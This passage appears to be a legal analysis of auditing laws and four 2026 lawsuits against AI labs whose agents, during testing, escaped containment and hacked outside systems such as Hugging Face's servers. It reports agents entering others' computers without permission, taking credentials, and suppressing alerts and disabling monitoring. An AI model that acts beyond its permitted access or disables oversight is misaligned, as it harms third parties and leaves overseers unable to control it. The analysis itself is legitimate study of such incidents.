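| California SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for approving expert auditors; audits are voluntary | In force 1 January 2027; agency's deadline 1 January 2028 |
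| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Very large developers would undergo assessment by licensed auditors | Not enacted |

California's SB 813 calls approved auditors independent verification organisations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of that system against an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An audited lab could show a jury the audit as evidence of care, but the claimant could reply that the auditor never looked at the test network.

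Earlier drafts would have given labs much more protection. One made certification by an approved body a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. A later draft replaced that with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could try to rebut. Legislators dropped both. It is not clear that either would have protected a lab in the 2026 tests, because a body that certified a finished model probably would not have certified the same model with its safeguards off.

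SB 813 does not protect the auditor from a victim's claim either. The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend or end an auditor's approval, so an approved firm that let a model attack outsiders could lose business and face a lawsuit.

**AB 1405** will also require registered auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, describe the limits of each audit and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). A firm may not audit a system that it materially designed or operated for the client. If Irregular had built and run a lab's test environment, it could not later certify that the environment was safe.

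AB 1405 probably does not cover a hacking test. Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 covered audits of whether a model met minimum safety or security requirements, which is closer to what Irregular does. Under the final wording, a firm that checks whether a lab contains its models properly may well be conducting a covered audit if the lab committed to such containment in its SB 53 framework, but a firm that only measures how well a model hacks probably is not. The ten-year record rule therefore may not apply to the logs that a hacked company would need.

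AB 1405 as enacted contains no immunity from civil claims and does not expressly let victims sue an auditor for breaking its rules. A victim might cite those rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a court could find that legislators wrote them to protect people who rely on audits, not bystanders.

**SB 315** makes Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether large AI developers comply with its safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer's published framework must address outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026), so an auditor could ask how the developer checks its testers' networks. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that developers must keep the full audit reports while they deploy the model and for five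 years afterward, publish redacted versions and send copies to the state. It gives 2027 as the year audits start, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), published after the governor signed the law, gives 2028.

Audit reports could help a claimant. If an auditor had told a lab in 2028 that nobody was checking its testers' internet connections, and a model escaped through one in 2029, the lab would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The developer must arrange the audit, and none of the duties described in these accounts protects a tester from being sued.

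### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would also require developers to report serious safety incidents. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

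The outside assessor would mainly judge whether a very large developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. PolicyRisk puts the threshold for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so the rule would cover very few companies. The assessor would need a federal licence. As with the California laws, this requirement might not cover a firm that only runs hacking tests. No published account of the bill describes a safe harbour for testers.

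The bill could affect victims more through the state laws it displaces. According to BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That would probably displace much of SB 315 and SB 53. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it is neither new nor specific to AI. AB 316 would probably survive too, because it removes a defence and imposes no duty to publish, audit or report.

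That version may not last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Her new version would override only less strict state laws and expand incident reporting.

In September, senators were debating going further by creating a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. Negligence law also has a duty of care, but a hacked company could not sue under one that only the commerce secretary can enforce. No one had said publicly what would count as reasonable. President Trump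 suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies.

### What a safe harbour for testers might look like

A safe harbour protects someone from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. None of these laws offers one to a tester whose client's model attacks an outsider. Proposals for safe harbours often address a different problem. In 2024, for example, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would not protect a tester from a company whose servers the model entered, because that company never agreed to it.

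Ohio's data protection law is a closer model. Since 2018 it has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence to certain negligence claims over stolen personal data. A similar rule for AI tests might require a sealed network, a check before every run, live monitoring and prompt notice to anyone harmed. A tester that met these requirements would have a defence if the system escaped through an unknown flaw.

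The main difficulty is choosing the standard testers must meet. Models' hacking skills improve quickly, and a list of controls written in early 2026 might have included a package service like the one OpenAI's agents broke through. A fixed list would also give testers little reason to do more than it requires. Ohio's law protects companies that were themselves hacked, but a safe harbour for AI testing would leave the loss with outsiders who had no part in the test. A law could avoid this by protecting the tester while keeping the lab liable, as the nuclear model does.

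### Would liability make tests safer?

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety" is for the technology's creators to be liable for it. He complained that labs were instead asking for liability shields or exemptions from competition law, according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026). Uren shares his view that reasonable controls would have prevented many of the incidents.

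Irregular's tests provide some support for this argument. The repair took less than a day, so lack of attention seems to have been a bigger problem than cost, and a company that may have to pay for accidents has a reason to look for such mistakes. A lab has even more reason to inspect its contractors if a cap leaves it with most of the bill.

The companies began to improve before anyone sued over the incidents. Anthropic announced new rules for testers in August, and the first lawsuit against OpenAI came in September. Bad publicity alone may have prompted the changes, but the companies surely expected lawsuits too, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

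Evidence from other industries is mixed. In the 1980s several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines as injury claims grew, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Safety testing could shrink too. A testing firm with a few dozen employees could leave the market after one uninsured judgment, and the labs might then do more testing in-house. That testing would be less independent and not necessarily better contained, since OpenAI's models escaped from an in-house test.

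In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This suggests that more liability does not always mean fewer accidents. The finding applies only weakly to AI tests, because pilots can do a great deal to avoid a crash, while a company that does not know about a test can do little to protect itself beyond securing its computers.

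The SC Media column predicts that more organisations will test AI models as the cost falls. If it is right, some of the new testers will be smaller and less experienced than Irregular. Supporters of liability would see that as a reason to require these testers to carry insurance, while opponents would expect the premiums to deter many of them.

### Would liability make companies keep quiet?

Anthropic's account of its own tests contains much that a claimant could use, including the broken exit command and the company's admission that it relied largely on one layer of defence. Google saw no need to announce Gemini's intrusions. A general counsel comparing the two might well advise the next company not to announce its incidents either.

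Google may have stayed silent, and OpenAI may have delayed telling Australia about the Medicare portal, for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit. Both companies gave explanations that are hard to check from outside but at least as plausible. Anthropic publicly disclosed a fourth incident after admitting to three.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a sailor who had hurt his back asked for the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The company argued that crews would stop speaking openly if injured people could read what they had said. A US federal appeals court ordered the company to hand over the minutes, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to hold routine safety reviews, chiefly the wish to avoid lawsuits. On that view, liability encourages a lab to investigate its tests even though the results may later be used against it.

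The reasoning does not apply to publication, which may bring a lab claims and no benefit. A duty to notify victims would partly solve this problem, because a lab would then be penalized for staying silent.

Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. A similar system for AI tests could collect near misses, such as a model that reached the internet and then stopped. It would not protect a lab whose model had broken into someone's servers, and the owner of those servers could still sue.

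## The first lawsuits, September to December 2026

By December 2026, four lawsuits in American state courts at least partly concerned AI systems under test. Two came from state attorneys general, one from a nonprofit law group and one from a coalition of four nonprofits. None of the plaintiffs is suing as the owner of a computer that a model broke into, or seeking compensation for a hacked company. The suits therefore mostly avoid the economic loss rule, which could defeat a victim's negligence claim, but they have other weaknesses. The plaintiffs' claims about fault are still allegations.

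Three of the suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets the state and some private parties sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

| Plaintiff and date | Defendants | Legal theory | What the plaintiff wants | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Injunction, penalties, damages, profits | Motion of 28 September for a temporary injunction |
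| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September | OpenAI | UCL, through California's hacking statute | Injunction | Complaint filed |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies | UCL | Injunction | Complaint filed |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | UCL and public nuisance | Injunction, penalties, restitution, profits | Complaint filed |

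### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts and a request for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it involved a federal law on children's online privacy. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), Florida replied that its claims rested only on state law and asked the judge to send the case back. The case evidently went back, because Uthmeier made his next request in the county court where he first sued.

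Uthmeier's request for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues, brought AI testing into the case. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. He also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

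A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and is seeking an order that serves the public interest. Uthmeier's main difficulty is that the hacking incidents have little to do with the claims he filed in June. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court overturned a preliminary order because it dealt with a matter outside the lawsuit. That decision does not bind a Florida judge, but OpenAI could similarly argue that an order about testing falls outside a lawsuit about what a chatbot tells its users. Uthmeier could try to solve this by amending his complaint.

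Florida's lawyers also argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed what they were asking for, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But supporting rules for every company does not mean agreeing to an order that binds only OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson made roughly this point in The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

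### LASST and the borrowed hacking statute

The safety group LASST filed the first lawsuit devoted to the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

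LASST argues that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, California's hacking statute. Only the owner or lessee of a hacked computer can sue under that statute, and LASST is neither. It therefore relies on the part of the UCL that covers unlawful business practices, which lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue a bank in this way for allegedly violating a federal savings law, although Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law itself.

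The UCL is also why LASST seeks no damages. The same court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private plaintiffs can obtain only an injunction and the return of money or property that the defendant took from them. OpenAI took no money from LASST, so LASST can expect only an injunction.

LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It cites AB 316, the California law that bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI could answer that the law only covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not LASST's. LASST would then have to argue that the staff time it spent after the attack is also a harm the AI caused. If a judge disagreed, OpenAI could raise the autonomy defence, but it would still be weak because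 OpenAI gave the agents their task.

### Does diverted staff time count as lost money?

Until 2004, practically anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and California voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the practice it is suing over.

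LASST alleges that the attack forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators, other organisations and the public. The leading case on such claims is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy, advising members and contacting state agencies. Aetna argued that the association had chosen to spend that time and so had not lost anything. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that an organisation can sue if it meets these conditions:

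- it had a genuine mission before the dispute began
- the practice threatened that mission
- it spent resources responding to the threat
- those resources did not go towards the lawsuit or preparations for it

LASST's explanation of its loss closely follows this ruling. It worked on AI safety before the attack, and teaching regulators about a new danger resembles what the doctors' association did. OpenAI is likely to focus on the last condition. LASST is a group of lawyers, and it sued ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Some of the work it describes was explaining "the facts, legal issues, and potential dangers", which a lawyer would also have to research to prepare a complaint. Time sheets, presentations and letters from August would help LASST show that it did some of this work for purposes other than the lawsuit.

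OpenAI could also argue that the attack didn't threaten LASST's mission the way Aetna's policy threatened the association's. The policy put direct pressure on the association's members, while the attack gave LASST another example to use in its warnings about AI. LASST would reply that a dangerous test threatens its mission of making science safe just as directly.

A later federal decision gives OpenAI another argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors' groups challenged the rules on an abortion drug and pointed to the money they had spent opposing them. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Federal standing rules do not apply in California's courts, but Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so a judge might read the 2023 ruling more narrowly. The California Supreme Court has not overruled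 it, though, and the state's lower courts have to follow it. LASST can probably survive an early motion to dismiss, but it could still lose on standing once OpenAI has seen its records.

### Four nonprofits against five AI companies

The suit of 12 November is much broader. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Platkin LLP leads the case and filed it with other lawyers, including one from LASST. The plaintiffs cite incidents outside hacking tests, such as an Anthropic model sending Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Claude getting past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. They allege that the companies do not understand or control their systems and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

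All the specific incidents in the complaint's introduction involve OpenAI or Anthropic. A judge will want to know what each of the other companies did wrong, because belonging to the same industry does not make one business liable for another's practices. Google and Meta at least had models that entered outsiders' systems during Irregular's tests. The plaintiffs will also need to show what each of the four organisations lost, and the suit's breadth makes that harder, because an organisation can more easily document its response to one attack than to the development of advanced AI in general.

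Much of the complaint consists of warnings by the companies' executives, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These warnings are good evidence that the executives knew of serious risks, but they do not prove that a particular practice was unlawful or unfair. A judge may also see a request to stop catastrophic risk as a matter for legislators.

### California's suit and the "over 80" events

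Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes Attorney General Rob Bonta's case as the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks. Bonta does not have to show that his office lost money, because Proposition 64 imposes that requirement only on private plaintiffs. He can also seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. A judge rather than a jury will decide the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in UCL cases, even when the state seeks penalties.

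Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are events the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". In some of the others, an agent may have got past a restriction without harming anyone.

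OpenAI could not easily keep its own admission out of court, but the number it admitted to proves little without details of what happened in each case. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to give him those details, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Now that he has sued, Bonta can request evidence through discovery and ask a judge to enforce his requests.

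OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep doing so, but it complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, pointing to the rest of the industry is a weak defence, and it might help Bonta, since a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

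**Misleading the public.** Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the strict control and constant oversight of its tests that it promised. This may be his safest claim, because he needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant its agents to hack anyone or that any victim had a recoverable loss. OpenAI would reply that general assurances about safety are too vague to be false. The claim therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI said something more specific, such as that staff monitored every test as it ran. A statement that the company took security seriously would probably be too vague.

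**The size of the penalties** depends on how the judge counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 events counted once against both named companies, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger sum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted individual marketing communications, so the total represents roughly 240,000 violations. If Bonta could show that hundreds of thousands of Californians received a misleading promise about OpenAI's testing, he might ask for a similar count.

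The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. Restitution under the UCL returns money a defendant took from its victims, but OpenAI's agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face, not money. Bonta's demand for OpenAI's profits would not obviously help Hugging Face either. He would also have to connect those profits to unlawful testing. OpenAI would point out that customers paid for its released products, not for the test that went wrong. Bonta might answer that the company earned more by launching models sooner than a safe testing programme would have allowed.

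### Can unsafe testing be a public nuisance?

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with the free use of property or the comfortable enjoyment of life. It becomes a public nuisance when it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, "at the same time". Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. A factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke is an example. The attorney general can ask a court to order the person responsible to end a public nuisance, which lawyers call abatement.

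Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who uses an internet-connected computer. According to Reuters, he also accuses the company of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services.

*People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017) is the best-known modern example of a broad nuisance claim in California. Ten cities and counties sued companies that had made lead paint or had taken over businesses that made it. A California appeals court upheld the finding that three of the companies had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint for use inside homes while knowing it endangered children. The court limited their responsibility to houses built before 1951. The companies later settled for $305 million to pay for removing the lead paint hazards.

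In one respect, OpenAI is more directly connected to the harm than the paint companies were. It ran the tests itself and could have stopped them at any time, whereas the paint companies had sold their product decades earlier and other people had put it on the walls. The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), partly because the company no longer controlled its drugs after selling them. That reasoning would not help a lab that still controlled its agents' computers.

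But the paint was still on the walls when the court gave its judgment, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had ended four months before Bonta sued. He would have to prove that a danger continues. The Associated Press reports that he cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If agents could still do this after the summer's repairs, the disclosure is much better evidence of a continuing danger than the attack.

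Bonta also has to show interference with a right that the public holds in common. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, pollution that stops a hundred landowners from using a stream on their own land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but pollution that kills the fish in a navigable river is, because everyone had a right to fish there. OpenAI would compare the companies whose servers its agents entered to the landowners, because the intrusions happened on different dates and each company has its own private right to keep intruders out.

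Bonta could reply that explosives stored in the middle of a city, another traditional example, can be a public nuisance before they go off because they endanger everyone nearby at once. On this view, the nuisance is the danger created by the tests, and the break-ins are only evidence of it. The *ConAgra* court also took a fairly generous view of public rights, treating the safety of a community's housing as a matter of common concern even though each house was private property.

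Explosives are the better comparison for an escape, where a developer repeatedly ran hacking models behind a barrier it knew they had already got past. The comparison is less persuasive for OpenAI's testing as a whole, most of which presumably harms nobody. A judge who accepts the theory may therefore limit it to tests of hacking ability or tests with reduced safeguards, and require evidence that many outsiders were at risk. The theory is plausible, but it extends existing law further than the deception claim does.

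### What "knowingly" means in each case

The plaintiffs all accuse OpenAI of knowing about the danger, but they do not all need to prove that it knew the same thing. Bonta said the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. OpenAI's warnings about its models' hacking abilities and its decision to test behind a barrier both support that accusation.

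LASST has to prove more, because the CDAFA requires that the defendant knowingly accessed a computer without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents "were running amok" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). But the public evidence does not clearly show that anyone at OpenAI knew, before the attack, that agents were entering other people's computers.

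The 80 events could help to settle this, depending on when OpenAI learned of them. If staff had recorded 20 of them before 11 July, for example, and several of those involved outsiders' systems, LASST could argue that OpenAI restarted its tests knowing that some agents would probably break into other people's computers. A judge might still say that awareness of a probability does not count as knowledge. If OpenAI found nearly all the events in a review after the attack, they would show how dangerous the tests had been but not what anyone knew at the time.

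Bonta has the same difficulty where he relies on hacking law, but he can also argue that the testing was unfair, that OpenAI's statements were deceptive and that the tests were a nuisance. In *ConAgra*, the companies' knowledge of the hazard had to be proved because they were liable for promoting a product. A defendant that carries out the dangerous activity itself can sometimes be liable in nuisance for negligence, so Bonta may not need to prove actual knowledge for the nuisance claim either.

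### What a court could order

An injunction prevents future harm and does not punish past conduct. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a California appeals court rejected a claim for an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law over alleged manipulation of the electricity market, because the plaintiff had not shown that the conduct was likely to happen again. OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, continued a wider review of model activity and notified the affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). OpenAI would argue that these changes make an injunction unnecessary.

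The plaintiffs would cite the later incidents in response. They could also point out that a company can drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient but would need a judge's permission to drop court-ordered ones.

The order would have to be specific. The Federal Trade Commission ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme after a billing computer exposed patients' records. A federal appeals court set the order aside in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. An order that OpenAI "test safely" would have the same defect, but an order to keep hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, or to stop every run after a serious alert, would be clear enough to enforce. Orders this specific could become outdated as testing methods change, so a judge would probably let either side ask for revisions.

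OpenAI may ask the court to leave the subject to legislators and regulators. California judges have sometimes refused UCL injunctions that would involve them in complicated economic policy or long-term supervision, as in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how a health insurer paid medical groups. This argument would be strong against the coalition's broad suit, but less persuasive against LASST's request for an order not to enter other people's computers, because the legislature has already made such access unlawful.

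### The Federal Trade Commission and the other states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though an investigation is not an accusation. If the agency brought a case, it could allege deception, much as Bonta has, or an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so the owners of hacked websites might qualify, and they could do little to avoid a test they did not know about.

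Victims will probably get little money through the FTC. They cannot sue under the FTC Act, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the US Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for victims directly in court. The agency also usually cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A settlement would more likely require OpenAI or Anthropic to follow a security programme and have it independently checked.

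Other states may sue too. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states had jointly asked the company to explain the Hugging Face attack. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which is misleading if it means a public launch. The states would need to correct this in any complaint, because some claims depend on whether a company has put a product on the market.

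### Why no hacked company appears to have sued

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI and has given no clear public reason. It did not immediately respond when ABC News asked about LASST's suit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". That suggests he would rather work with other companies than sue them, but he was talking about safety in general and did not rule out a claim.

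Hugging Face has some good reasons to wait. A judge might treat its loss as purely economic and dismiss a negligence claim, while the hacking statutes would require it to prove intent or knowledge. OpenAI would demand records about the flaws in Hugging Face's own security. Hugging Face's known losses may also be small compared with the cost of suing OpenAI, a much larger company that is one of its customers. The two companies could have settled or agreed to postpone the dispute without announcing it.

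Hugging Face loses little by waiting for now. A victim generally has two years to sue under the federal hacking statute and three under California's, counted from the act or from the discovery of the damage, so Hugging Face has until at least July 2028. Meanwhile, Bonta and LASST may obtain internal messages that show what OpenAI knew. If a court made a final finding against OpenAI on an issue that Hugging Face would also have to prove, California law might stop OpenAI from disputing it again in a later case. A settlement with Bonta would probably contain no such finding, since companies usually settle without admitting fault.

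The victims of Irregular's tests do not appear to have sued anyone either. Most remain unnamed, and a lawsuit would normally make their identities and weak security public. Some may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and others may have settled.

None of the four suits names Irregular or any other outside tester as a defendant. This makes sense for LASST, whose case concerns a test that OpenAI ran itself. The coalition sued all four labs whose models got out through Irregular's network, but not Irregular itself. Its complaint is about how companies develop advanced AI, and Irregular develops none of the models. Bonta's complaint includes 100 unnamed "Doe" defendants, a common device in California that lets a plaintiff add parties later. He could therefore add a tester if he found that one had contributed to the events in his suit.

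The labs have little reason to seek contribution from Irregular in the three California cases, because the plaintiffs are not asking for damages. Irregular's share of the blame will matter more if one of its victims sues for the cost of a break-in.
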